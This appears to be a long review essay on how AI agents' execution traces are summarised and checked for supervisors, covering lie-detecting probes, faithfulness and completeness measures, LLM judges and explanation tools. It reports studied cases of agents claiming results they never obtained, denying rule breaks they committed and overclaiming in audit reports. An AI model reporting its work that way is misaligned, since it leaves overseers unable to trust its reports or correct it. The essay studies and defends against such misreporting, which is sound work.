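About a quarter of the probe's alarms were false, and it missed between 12 and 17 per cent of the false reports. In one task, the agent had to find the last ingredient of a puzzle in a presentation that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning this, and the probe put the risk at 0.0004. The probe may also fail on unfamiliar work. Without web searches in its training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on them, although a few labelled examples restored most of its accuracy.

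When the risk passed 0.5, the software told the agent to check what evidence it had really obtained. False reports fell from between 33 and 81 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. But Xu and colleagues ran this test only on the impossible tasks, where admitting failure is always correct, so it doesn't show how often a false alarm would lead an agent to disown work it had done.

The probe is an outside observer with some of Debrief's inside access and some of its drawbacks. Each model needs its own probe, and running it requires the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide. The probe also outputs only a single number, which can warn a supervisor to distrust a summary but can't correct it.

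### The right action for the wrong reason

Suppose a programmer left a condition out of the simulated pilot's firing rule, so the pilot fires at whatever aircraft it considers the main threat, even if no one has confirmed that the aircraft is hostile. When the main threat is a confirmed enemy within range, the pilot is correct to fire, but the same rule could later lead it to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

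An observer like VISTA's would compare the pilot's beliefs with the conditions in the design, find that they match, and write, "The pilot is firing because the contact is a confirmed enemy within range." The pilot is firing and the contact is a confirmed enemy within range, but that is not why the pilot is firing. Taylor and colleagues' panel did help people notice right actions taken for wrong reasons, but it could do so only if the display showed some sign of the reason, and here it would show none. The records in Luckcuck and colleagues' executive would also show nothing wrong.

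Debrief would remove the belief that the contact is hostile, rerun the decision, and find that the pilot still fires, so it would leave the confirmation out of its list of reasons. A user who knew the rules might notice the omission, but Debrief wouldn't point it out, because it has no record of what the designers intended. A program that compared Debrief's list with the design could write the sentence the supervisor needs: "The pilot is firing at a confirmed enemy, but it would have fired without the confirmation."

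A language-model agent can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a company asks an agent to look up the notice period in a contract. The file won't open, but the agent replies, "According to the contract, the notice period is 30 days." By luck, that is what the contract says. Anyone who checks the answer will approve it, yet the report is unfaithful by Xu and colleagues' definition, and the agent's next guess may be wrong. The self-report is misleading, whereas an observer that reads the tool results would report that the agent answered 30 days without managing to open the contract.

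If the file had opened and the model had ignored it, the trace would look normal, and the observer would be as wrong as it was about the missile. A tester using Johnson's method could still find the fault by changing 30 to 45 in the file and running the agent several times, since its output varies by chance. If the agent keeps answering 30, it isn't using the contract. This test is practical before deployment but much too slow for a supervisor waiting for an answer. A live summary should therefore claim no more than the trace supports, such as "It opened the contract, and it has answered 30 days."

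## Whether the summary is accurate

Even a summary that claims as little as "It opened the contract, and it has answered 30 days" can mislead. The program that wrote it may have misread the trace, the trace may record a failed attempt to open the file as a success, or the file may contain last year's contract. A supervisor who discovers the mistake needs to know which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

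### Where errors get in

The system forms beliefs about the world, the trace records what the system believes and does, and the summary describes the trace. Checking accuracy therefore means checking whether the summary matches the trace, whether the trace matches the system, and whether the system's beliefs match the world. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) prints in full a run in which the summary clearly does not match the trace. A user had asked a team of AI agents whether the water flow in an industrial chiller showed any anomalies in a particular week. One agent downloaded the sensor data. Another ran an anomaly detector, which returned no output, not even "no anomalies". A summarising agent then told the user that there had been anomalies. The opposite error, denying something that did happen, appears in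 *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests agents on a bank's conduct rules. In 26.1 per cent of the 287 conversations where an agent broke a rule, two AI judges agreed that its message denied the action it had carried out.

The trace can also misrepresent the system. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis and colleagues point out that the public traces in a collection called TRAIL consist mostly of the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools. The summary "It answered without looking anything up" would match such a trace but might still be false. Comparing the summary with the trace can't reveal this kind of error. Someone has to check evidence outside the trace, for example by looking for a file to learn whether it exists. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit in automatic judges that treat the material they are given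 as all the evidence.

Finally, the system may be wrong about the world, as the imaginary drone would be if its gauge read 41 per cent when the battery was at 70. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 693 agent traces for testing error detection. Of the 443 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 73 went wrong because a user gave the agent incorrect information, and 18 because the agent retrieved an incorrect source. The summary "It takes the meeting to be on Tuesday, because the user said so" is accurate even if the meeting is on Wednesday.

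Two errors can cancel out. If the drone's gauge wrongly read 41 and its summary misreported that as 70, the battery's true charge, the summary would be right about the battery by accident but wrong about the reading the drone was acting on. Someone who tested the battery would approve the summary and still not know why the drone was flying home.

An error in a summary can also become part of the trace. When an agent runs out of room for its transcript, it often writes a summary for itself and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looks in such summaries for rules that nobody gave. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of them and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. They read only the summaries that a filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. If an agent's summary invented a rule that it must wait for approval,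 a later report that "It is waiting for approval, as instructed" would match the trace, although nobody had given that instruction. A program that checks summaries therefore has to follow an instruction back to the person who gave it.

### Five statements out of six

Two measures describe how well a summary matches a trace. Support is the share of the summary's statements that the trace backs up. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts in the trace that the summary includes. A faithful summary has 100 per cent support, and a complete one includes every fact the supervisor needs.

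Suppose the drone's supervisor reads this at 14:13:

"The drone is flying home. It turned back at 14:10 because it lost radio contact. It has photographed seven of the twelve kilometres. It is five kilometres away, with 35 per cent of its charge left."

Suppose also that the trace contains eight facts relevant to the supervisor.

| Fact in the trace | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The drone is flying home | Yes |
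| It turned back at 14:10 | Yes |
| It did so because its charge was only enough for the trip and the reserve | No |
| It has photographed seven of twelve kilometres | Yes |
| It is five kilometres away | Yes |
| It has 35 per cent of its charge left | Yes |
| It should land at 14:22 | No |
| Someone is standing on the landing spot | No |

The summary makes six statements, counting the turn and the reason for it separately. The trace supports five of them, so support is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Those five statements cover five of the eight facts, so coverage is 5/8, or about 63 per cent.

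It is easy to improve one measure while making the other worse. If the summary were only "The drone is flying home", its support would be 100 per cent and its coverage 12.5 per cent. Copying out the whole trace would give perfect coverage but be useless to read. Both measures also treat all facts as equal. If the summary mentioned the person on the landing spot instead of the remaining charge, neither number would change, but the supervisor would act differently. Coverage is only meaningful once someone has decided which facts are relevant.

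Some statements can be checked by counting. In one run that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reproduces, Claude Fable 5 overclaimed in its report on a security audit, and the log shows that it had seen text from 41 of the 100 files. But most statements have to be checked by reading, and automatic checkers are much better at detecting unsupported statements than omissions. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, language models that checked the notes scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising missing content. Omissions are harder to notice because the checker first has to work out what the note should have included.

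Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helps to find omissions. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 per cent of those without one. It caught 58.9 per cent of the omissions that a severity scale rated critical, which is much better than chance, but a supervisor relying on it could still miss the rest.

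### From a log to a report with pointers

Vineis and colleagues, at Sapienza University of Rome, published a method in September 2026 that makes checking part of the writing process. It turns a language-model agent's trace into a structured report, then rewrites the report in plain English for non-programmers. It checks only whether the explanation matches the trace, not whether the agent's answer is correct.

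To illustrate the method, suppose someone asks an agent whether the town's library or its theatre is older, and who designed the older building.

1. Software converts the raw log into numbered steps, each with an action and its observations. It sorts the observations into six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what came back from outside.
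2. A language model splits the goal into requirements, each small enough to settle separately. Here they are the library's opening year, the theatre's opening year and the architect's name. A rule about form, such as "answer in one sentence", would be another requirement.
3. At each step, the model judges whether the agent is treating each requirement as settled. It infers this commitment from the agent's next action. If the agent has read only about the library and now searches for the library's architect, it is acting as if it already knew the theatre's age.
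4. The model looks for evidence that would settle each requirement. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own reflections and tool inputs, and external evidence from tool outputs and other feedback. The model must give a pointer to the trace for every commitment and every piece of evidence.
5. Ordinary code checks the pointers. It rejects any that lead nowhere or to the wrong type of entry, such as a reflection cited as external evidence. A requirement without a valid pointer stays open. An optional extra check asks whether the cited text really settles the requirement.
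6. Code compares the commitment with the evidence, assigns a label and notes what has changed since the previous step.
7. A language model writes an explanation of each step and a short overall summary. It works from the finished report, under instructions to mention only what the report contains.

Each requirement has three values: the commitment β, the internal evidence ε-int and the external evidence ε-ext. Each value is 1 if settled and 0 if open, so there are eight combinations. The table applies them to the theatre's opening year.

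| β | ε-int | ε-ext | Label | What the agent might have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully Grounded | Found the year on a web page, noted it and moved on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self Grounded | Recalled a year and moved on without looking it up |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally Grounded | Found the year and moved on without noting it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine Gap | Found nothing and kept searching |
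| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | Found and recalled nothing, but moved on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed Internal Evidence | Recalled a year but searched for it anyway |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed External Evidence | Found the year but searched again |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed Recognition | Found the year, noted it and still searched again |

Vineis and colleagues class the first four as cases where behaviour and evidence agree, and the last four as mismatches. This classification doesn't measure how sensible the behaviour is. An agent that trusts its memory counts as a match and one that checks its memory counts as a mismatch, though a supervisor should probably worry more about the first. A summary could address this by stating where the evidence came from, as in "It is relying on its own recollection that the theatre opened in 1925."

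The pointers are the most useful part for a situation summary, because they can become its links. Code can confirm that a pointer leads to a search result, but a person or a model still has to read the result to see whether it gives the year. The optional check uses a language model for this. The last step also relies on a model following its instructions. It seems to have followed them well, since people judged all 32 explanations they read from the full method to be broadly faithful to the reports behind them.

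### 0.816 against 0.061

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. Of these, 348 came from GAIA, whose questions may need web searches, calculations or documents, and 200 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. For 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, a human annotator built the same kind of report by hand. The researchers then scored the generated reports against the hand-made ones:

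NFI = Σₜ matched(*G*ₜ, *H*ₜ) / Σₜ |*H*ₜ|

NFI stands for "normalized faithfulness of the intermediate representation". *H*ₜ is the set of requirements in the hand-made report at step *t*, *G*ₜ is the set in the generated report, and "matched" counts the ones the generated report got right. Three requirements over ten steps make 30 entries, so a generated report that got 24 right would score 0.8. NFI is closer to coverage than to support, despite its name, because the denominator counts only the entries in the hand-made report.

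The full method averaged 0.816. When the researchers gave the same language model the trace and the report format and asked it to fill in everything at once, it averaged 0.061, and 74 per cent of its reports scored zero.

The scoring was very strict, which may have widened the gap. An entry failed if any part of it was wrong, including the label and the choice of supporting evidence. Suppose each entry had five parts and the errors were independent. A model that got each part right 57 per cent of the time would get about 6 per cent of entries entirely right, and one that got each part right 96 per cent of the time would get 82 per cent. So the simple prompt may have produced reports that were about half right, which is still bad but much better than a score of 0.061 makes them look. With that prompt, the model also had to work out the labels itself, while the full method left them to code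 that can't misapply the table.

The model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small one, and a stronger model might do much better with a single prompt. The full method also went through the trace step by step, which can help a lot by itself. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 whole traces, it found the step where the error began in 32.7 per cent of the faulty runs. When they gave it the traces one step at a time, it found that step in 42.7 per cent, but it had to process more than three times as much text. A fairer comparison would test the method against a plain prompt at every step, with code to fill in the labels.

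The human ratings of the finished explanations are more convincing, since strict matching doesn't affect them. People rated overall quality positively for 97 per cent of the explanations from the full method, compared with 31 per cent of those that a model wrote straight from the trace. When the same narrator worked from a report that the model had filled in all at once, 55 per cent got a positive rating, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from building the report carefully.

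People also rated 73 per cent of the direct explanations positively for completeness but judged 46 per cent of them outright unfaithful to the trace, so an explanation can seem complete while getting the events wrong.

All this evidence comes from 12 questions in question answering, where a fact in a search result can settle whether a requirement is met. A task like "Make the login page reliable" is much harder to divide into requirements that can be checked this way. The method also did worst on the TRAIL traces, averaging 0.644, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 on traces from the two agents the researchers built. The missing tool calls are a plausible reason, although TRAIL's agent differed in other ways too.

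To cover more traces than people could read, Vineis and colleagues also had another language model, Muse Spark 1.2, rate the explanations. The model rated overall quality far too highly. Of the 23 direct explanations that both rated, people rated 22 per cent positively and the model 83 per cent. (The 31 per cent above is for all 26 direct explanations that people rated.) Across all three versions, the model identified only 9 of the 25 explanations that people considered incomplete.

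The automatic judge was much stricter when asked to compare each explanation with the full method's structured report. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful to the trace, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. A judge like this could flag summaries for a person to check, but it couldn't replace that person.

### The next action hasn't happened yet

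The method explains finished runs and would need some changes to produce a live summary. Vineis and colleagues infer β, the agent's commitment at step *t*, from its action at step *t* + 1, and at the latest step that action hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the agent has just read that the library opened in 1911 and has found nothing about the theatre. The trace so far is the same whether the agent next searches for the theatre or goes straight to the library's architect. In the first case the label is "Genuine Gap" and there is no problem, but in the second the label is "Ungrounded" and the supervisor may want to step in.

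One solution is to wait for the next action, which keeps the summary one step behind. That may be fine for an agent that acts every few seconds, but not for one that has been waiting 11 minutes for a build. It seems better to give β a third value, "not yet known", and report only the evidence: "It has found the library's opening year but not the theatre's." The summary can still include the labels for earlier steps. This is less of a problem for a BDI agent, because its trace records its intentions.

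### Finding false statements automatically

A summary may repeat false statements from the agent's own entries. Researchers call such statements hallucinations when a language model makes them fluently and without support.

Liu and colleagues tested how well 13 language models find the earliest step whose correction would have turned a wrong final answer into the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7 per cent for random guesses. Misuse of tools was by far the hardest error to find, with an average of 11.6 per cent for the five commercial models. Long runs were harder too. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3 per cent of runs with up to five steps, but only 23.9 per cent of those with 11 or more.

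These results probably make automatic detection look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues threw out every trace on which four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed about the error, so only the disputed cases remain. The task was also hard for people, and annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9 per cent of cases. However, the definition ignores false statements that did no harm, so an agent that guessed a notice period correctly without opening the contract would count as faultless.

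Newer models still have this problem. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted false statements in agent traces and asked 14 models which traces contained one. Half the traces were clean, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 did best in English, with 72.4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Chinese, with 64.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for 16 per cent of the study's ordinary English factual passages but for less than 1 per cent of the English agent traces, even though its accuracy was about the same on both. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, although Qiu and colleagues found that models' scores on the two were strongly correlated.

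Badave and colleagues studied which kinds of false statement a language-model judge misses. Their collection, Trajel, contains 225 traces of agents working on industrial maintenance questions. Human reviewers and the judge each marked five types of error in the traces, and the reviewers did not see the judge's verdicts.

| Type of error | What the agent did | Share the judge caught |
|---|---|---|
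| Procedural | Skipped a required step, or claimed one it hadn't done | 78 of 95 |
| Factual | Contradicted the data | 50 of 65 |
| Scope | Acted outside its role in the team | 33 of 49 |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that didn't follow | 4 of 21 |
| Referential | Cited an earlier result that didn't exist | 3 of 17 |

When the judge only had to decide whether a run contained any error, it caught 141 of the 153 runs where people found one, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs. It scored 0.855 on F1, a standard measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, compared with 0.812 for a program that flagged every run.

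The judge's weakness on logical and referential errors matters for situation summaries, which depend on links such as "because" and "so that". The prompt may have caused some of the misses. It described referential errors as mentions of things that don't exist, which is not quite the same as citing an earlier result that never happened. It also had sections for the agent's thinking and final response but no separate section for tool outputs, and a judge can't easily spot an invented result without seeing the real ones.

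Badave and colleagues suggest that simpler signals could stop an agent during a run. In Trajel, 9.1 per cent of the runs that a separate evaluation had marked as clear and well justified contained a false statement, compared with 94.3 per cent of the others. But that mark is given at the end of a run, and judging that an agent justified its claims is close to judging that it didn't invent them. The signal would need to be tested on unfinished runs before anyone relied on it to interrupt one.

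Automatic judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether an agent's work met specific criteria and agreed with human graders on 250 of 278 decisions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored individual steps using a detailed guide. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with experts was 0.851, almost the same as the experts' 0.874 with one another. This comparison covered only 50 steps.

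A program that checks summaries should therefore take each statement, fetch the entry it points to, and ask a model whether that entry supports it, rather than asking whether the whole summary is accurate. For the drone's summary this means six questions, and the statement about radio contact should fail because no entry records a lost link. But GPT-6.1 Sol passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed, and at that rate about one false statement in six would get through. The six questions also wouldn't reveal that someone was standing on the landing spot.

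## What the summary should include and what it should link to

Whether a summary is complete depends on what its reader has to decide. The drone's summary at 14:13 left out the person standing on the landing spot. That is the most important fact in the trace for someone who has to keep the spot clear, but a technician planning tomorrow's battery tests doesn't need it.

### Complete for which decision?

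A summary is complete for a decision if the supervisor would make the same choice after reading everything else in the trace and the design knowledge. In symbols, *c*(*S*) = *c*(*F*), where *S* is the facts in the summary, *F* is all the available facts, and *c*(*X*) is the option the supervisor would choose based on *X*.

The definition uses all the facts at once because some of them matter only in combination. The drone waits overhead if its landing spot is occupied, so a supervisor who learns only that someone is standing there may let it wait. A supervisor who learns only that the drone will arrive with 15 per cent of its charge may also do nothing, since that is the planned reserve. A supervisor who knows both facts can work out that the drone can wait about seven minutes at the rate it has been using charge, and will ask the person to move.

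This definition is still lenient, because a poor summary can lead to the right choice by luck. When the landing spot is empty, "The drone is flying home" correctly gives the supervisor no reason to act, but the program would have written the same sentence if someone were standing there. A stricter definition requires *c*(*S*) = *c*(*F*) in every situation in which the program would produce that text. Under this definition, the sentence is not complete for the decision about the landing spot, even when the spot is empty.

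Several people might read the same summary at 14:13:

| What the reader has to decide | Facts that could change the decision |
|---|---|
| Whether to clear the landing spot now | Arrival time, who is on the spot, how long the drone can wait |
| Whether to send a second drone to finish the survey | Which five kilometres remain, the wind along them |
| Whether to let a helicopter cross the area | Position, height, planned route |
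| Whether to ground the drone for a battery check | Charge at take-off, rate of use, date of the last gauge test |

These lists hardly overlap. Each new decision tends to require its own facts, but a person can read only about 40 words in ten seconds. With enough different readers, any summary of that length will leave out facts that some of them need. One sentence may be enough for a single supervisor with one routine decision. But the program often has no information about which decision its reader faces, and the reader may not know until they see a problem mentioned in the summary.

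The one decision all these readers share is whether to look further. A short summary has a realistic chance of including everything they need for that decision, and it can link to the other facts. This is still a demanding standard, because the summary has to give some sign of anything that would make a reader want to open a link.

### The whole truth, or a small part of it

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues distinguished the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. They varied both in explanations of a music recommender and examined how well people understood it. Completeness mattered more than soundness. More complete explanations helped people understand the recommender better and made them think that paying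 attention was worth the effort. People found heavily oversimplified explanations more mentally demanding and trusted them less.

This is some evidence against making explanations as short as possible. But Kulesza and colleagues' participants were learning how a recommender works in general, and had time to study it. A supervisor who has to act within minutes has a different task, and would find a complete account of the drone a nuisance.

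In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso had mobile robots describe their routes in English with an adjustable amount of detail. The descriptions vary along three settings, which together they called the verbalization space. Abstraction determines the vocabulary, from map coordinates up to named rooms and corridors. Locality determines how much of the route the robot describes, such as all of it or a single floor. Specificity determines how much the robot says about that portion, from a general picture to a detailed narrative.

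Here is an invented delivery route at two settings:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Rooms and floors | Coordinates and distances |
| Locality | Whole route | Third floor only |
| Specificity | General picture | Detailed narrative |
| Text | "I went from the post room to room 312 in nine minutes." | "I left the lift at (4, 20) and drove 18 metres along the corridor to (22, 20). I stopped for four minutes at a closed door. Then I turned left and drove 6 metres to (22, 26)." |

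Both descriptions are true, but only the detailed one mentions the closed door. Someone who could have the door propped open before the next delivery wouldn't learn of the problem from the brief version, or have any reason to ask for more detail. A general setting for detail applies equally to unusual events and routine parts of the route. It would be better to include the door even in the brief version, which adds seven words: "I went from the post room to room 312 in nine minutes, four of them at a closed door."

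### Omissions that mislead

In the closed door example, the goal is blocked, meaning the system still has it but can't pursue it. A summary that lists activities can easily leave out a blocked goal, because there may be no activity to list.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read a chat summary suggesting that an AI research agent had run an experiment successfully. When the participant checked the record of the run, they found that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. To avoid this, a program can check the system's current goals as well as its recent actions, and mention any goal that has stalled.

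The summary shouldn't report every failure. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build systems of several language-model agents. One pointed out that a later action may make up for one that failed, so looking at a single agent's behaviour can be misleading. If an agent fails to download a dataset but then finds the same dataset elsewhere, the summary should link to the record of the failed download rather than describe it.

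A summary can also mislead by leaving out an alternative that the system abandoned. "The drone is flying home" suggests a finished survey unless the summary adds that five kilometres remain unsurveyed. In research work, the abandoned alternatives may be possible lines of enquiry. The 28 agent runs in Suh and colleagues' main study lasted 84 minutes on average, and in a typical run the agent ruled out about 6 options and deferred about 22. A short summary should include only those that the supervisor asked for or would have assumed. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed found out by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. That limit would have been worth its own sentence in a summary.

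An expected event that did not occur is the hardest omission to detect, because the trace has no entry for it. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) gives an example from RepairAgent, a language-model agent that repairs faulty programs. A bug in RepairAgent's own software kept its proposed change from reaching the code, although the tool for making the change reported success. A summary based on the log would have led the supervisor to believe that the agent had edited the file.

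Knowing what a tool is meant to do can help a user notice when it hasn't done it. The description of an editing tool, for example, implies that the file should change. Hutter and Pradel's software saves the state of the code after each tool call, so a user can see when an "edit" changed nothing.

### Cutting reasons down to the ones in question

Leaving out facts that the reader already takes for granted is a safer way to save words. Someone who asks why the drone is flying home may want to know why it is doing that instead of finishing the survey. Philosophers and psychologists call this a contrastive question, and they call the alternative the foil. Reasons that apply equally to the action and the foil, such as the drone's general goal of serving its owner, don't help answer the question.

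*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns this into a procedure. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card before getting coffee from a staff kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague's office was not an option because she was out, and that it preferred the kitchen to the coffee shop. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The procedure goes through the tree of goals and drops everything above the point where the two options diverge. If the questioner names no alternative, it checks every possible one and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them.

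Contrastive answers shorten long explanations more than short ones. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared full answers with contrastive ones. Once the full answer had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

He then tested both kinds on people recruited online. After he removed careless or inconsistent respondents, 104 of 161 remained. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced reliably more trust than no explanation. In two of the scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right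 thing than those who had read none.

The systems in these scenarios behaved sensibly, so more confidence was appropriate. With a faulty system, an explanation that made people doubt it might be more useful, but the study didn't test this. Its results therefore don't show that supervisors are better off without reasons.

At the end of the survey, everyone also compared the two explanations for each scenario directly. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no clear preference in the others. The cases where the short version lost are instructive:

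- The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. Its short explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". It left out that the first side was ready.
- The drone flew towards a charging station. Its short explanation was that it was not yet at the station. It left out that its battery was low.

In the pancake scenario, the program used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil. Winikoff suggests that readers didn't see this as a likely alternative, so the answer didn't match their question. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The same mismatch can occur in a situation summary, where the program has to guess the foil. A reasonable guess is whatever the supervisor last had reason to expect. For the drone at 14:13, that is continuing the survey.

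### Several drones at once

There is more reason to leave things out when one person supervises several systems. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, in *Human-agent Explainability*, showed 27 students a simulation of drones delivering parcels. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw every message from every drone, such as "Package 4 is damaged. I can't deliver it", and eight saw only the messages to which the drones had given a priority above a fixed threshold.

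Students who saw explanations of either kind rated their understanding higher than those who saw none, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. In the last part of the simulation, with ten drones and 16 parcels, students who saw everything were more inclined to agree that the explanations had too many details (3.5 compared with 2.5). But they also tended to be more confident that one viewing was enough to understand the simulation, though that difference could easily be chance. These are all the students' own ratings, so we don't know which group understood the simulation better.

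A fixed threshold can also filter out a message that matters to the group. A drone may give a low priority to "I am waiting for the landing spot to clear", which is routine for most of the day. It is no longer routine if three other drones are due at the same spot, but the waiting drone may not have information about them, so the filter has to take account of the whole group.

*Explainable Agents as Static Web Pages* (Mualla, Kampik and colleagues, 2020) describes another version of the simulation, built with BDI agents. It runs entirely in the reader's web browser, so researchers can share it as a link without a special server. The page shows a map and a table of each drone's current goal and other hidden information, rather than linked explanations like those VISTA produced. Alerts appear over the map and table when a drone is stranded or otherwise behaves unexpectedly.

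The page has three modes. The basic mode shows the full table. The second picks out the most important information across all the drones and adds alerts about problems. In the third, the alerts follow the pattern "Agent A is doing P because of C", and the reader has to infer the "instead of Q". Mualla and colleagues built this version for future experiments and report no results from it. Its alerts still illustrate a sensible approach, which is to keep routine information in a table for people to consult and alert them to unexpected behaviour.

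### What a link can do

Links let a summary stay short while still giving readers access to everything it leaves out. VISTA's summaries already had links, but a link can serve several purposes, and a program should choose one before adding the link.

| Purpose of the link | Phrase in the drone's summary | What opens |
|---|---|---|
| To give detail | "the survey *unfinished*" | A map of the seven kilometres done and the five remaining |
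| To show evidence | "*low charge*" | The gauge readings since take-off, with their times |
| To ask a further question | "*flying home*" | "Why not land nearby?", "What if the wind rises?" |

Detail expands on what the summary says, so if the summarising program has misread the trace, the detail may repeat the mistake. An evidence link should therefore lead to the original entry, unaltered by the program. A supervisor who doubts that the charge is low needs the gauge readings rather than more text about the charge.

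A link to a further question is useful when the answer depends on what the reader has in mind. MIRIAM, which Helen Hastie, Javier Chiyah Garcia, David Robb and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University built for operators of underwater vehicles, took this idea further by letting people type their own questions. It combined the usual mission display with a chat window where operators could set reminders and ask about the vehicles' status, faults and progress, such as why a vehicle was coming to the surface. Operators can't see the vehicles, so they depend almost entirely on such reports.

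Robb and colleagues evaluated the interface in *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018) and found evidence that it helped operators maintain situation awareness, whatever their style of thinking. In the second study, *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia and colleagues examined the explanations. They asked an expert to think aloud about why the vehicles behaved as they did, and used the expert's account to build a model of the possible reasons. Then they varied how many reasons an explanation gave and how detailed it was. In an online test with operators, the best explanations gave several possible reasons in few words.

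This fits Kulesza and colleagues' result that covering more is worth it. It also suits outside observers, since they often can't tell which of several reasons applies. "It is surfacing, either to get a position fix or because it has finished the survey" is short and honest, and an operator can check each possibility.

*Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems* extends the range of follow-up questions users can ask about plans for underwater vehicles by adding concepts such as the distance a vehicle travels and how close it comes to something. In a qualitative study, these concepts helped users express what they wanted from a mission and get more useful information from the answers.

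### Layers in tools for language-model agents

Language-model agents produce such long transcripts that recent tools put one or more layers of summary on top of them. Three tools from 2026 do this in different ways.

| Tool | Layers, starting at the top | Study | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper | A sentence on each event; the full message or code change | 12 people, half with the tool and half with raw logs | Found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 |
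| DiLLS | Activities; actions; operations | 12 developers, each with the tool and with a version that showed only operations | Found more potential errors, with less mental effort |
| Atlas | Research goal; decisions; papers, experiments and other products | 14 researchers, each with the tool and with a chat workspace | Rated their grasp of the agent's decisions at 6.0, compared with 3.8 |

AgentStepper shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's software and the language model and the other between the software and its tools. A second language model reduces each message to one sentence. Hutter and Pradel also give this second model the previous message and tell it to mention only what differs, because agents repeatedly send the same long instructions. This removes much of the repetition, but the summary might also leave out a problem that persists from one message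 to the next. Clicking the sentence opens the whole message, and another link opens the exact lines of code that changed.

Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run, in which the agent became stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was only slightly higher with AgentStepper (67 per cent) than with the raw logs (64 per cent). They then had 12 minutes for each of two bugs, and the tool seemed to help much more. Hutter and Pradel report this difference as significant. But if the tool made no difference, a standard exact test on the 22 attempts gives about a 7 per cent probability of a gap at least that unlikely. The attempts also aren't independent, because each person made two.

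One of the bugs was RepairAgent's missing edit. Hutter and Pradel think the display of code changes helped people find it, because that information was very hard to get from the logs. If so, a link to evidence helped more with this bug than the summaries did. People who used AgentStepper were also less frustrated, averaging 2.4 out of 7 compared with 5.4 for the others.

DiLLS takes its layers from activity theory, a way of describing human work. An activity is the whole undertaking, actions are the steps towards it, each with its own goal, and operations are what someone concretely does. For an agent that analyses a share, the activity might be the analysis, one action might be judging the mood of the market from the news, and one operation might be a particular web search. Sheng and colleagues chose these layers because the developers they interviewed needed different summaries at different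 times. One developer sometimes wanted a quick look at updates across all the plans, and at other times wanted the operations within a single plan. The program fills in the upper layers by asking a language model questions about the run. The answers can include connections that are not in the log, such as whether what the agents did matched what they had planned, but a reader may then need the lowest layer to check the upper two.

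Atlas presents a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show what the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and each ruled-out branch has the agent's recorded reason. The researcher can go from a finding to the decision that led to it, and back. In the main study, each of the 14 participants submitted two research questions, and the agent worked on both. Participants then had 20 minutes to review each run, one with Atlas and the other with a chat window and a document viewer.

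The log in the chat window contained the same abandoned paths as the tree, but participants often didn't notice them there. One participant, scrolling through the long transcript, compared checking it to "productive procrastination". With the tree, eight participants treated the deferred and ruled-out paths as a list of things they might try next. Median workload on a 20-point scale was 12.0 with the chat log and 8.8 with the tree.

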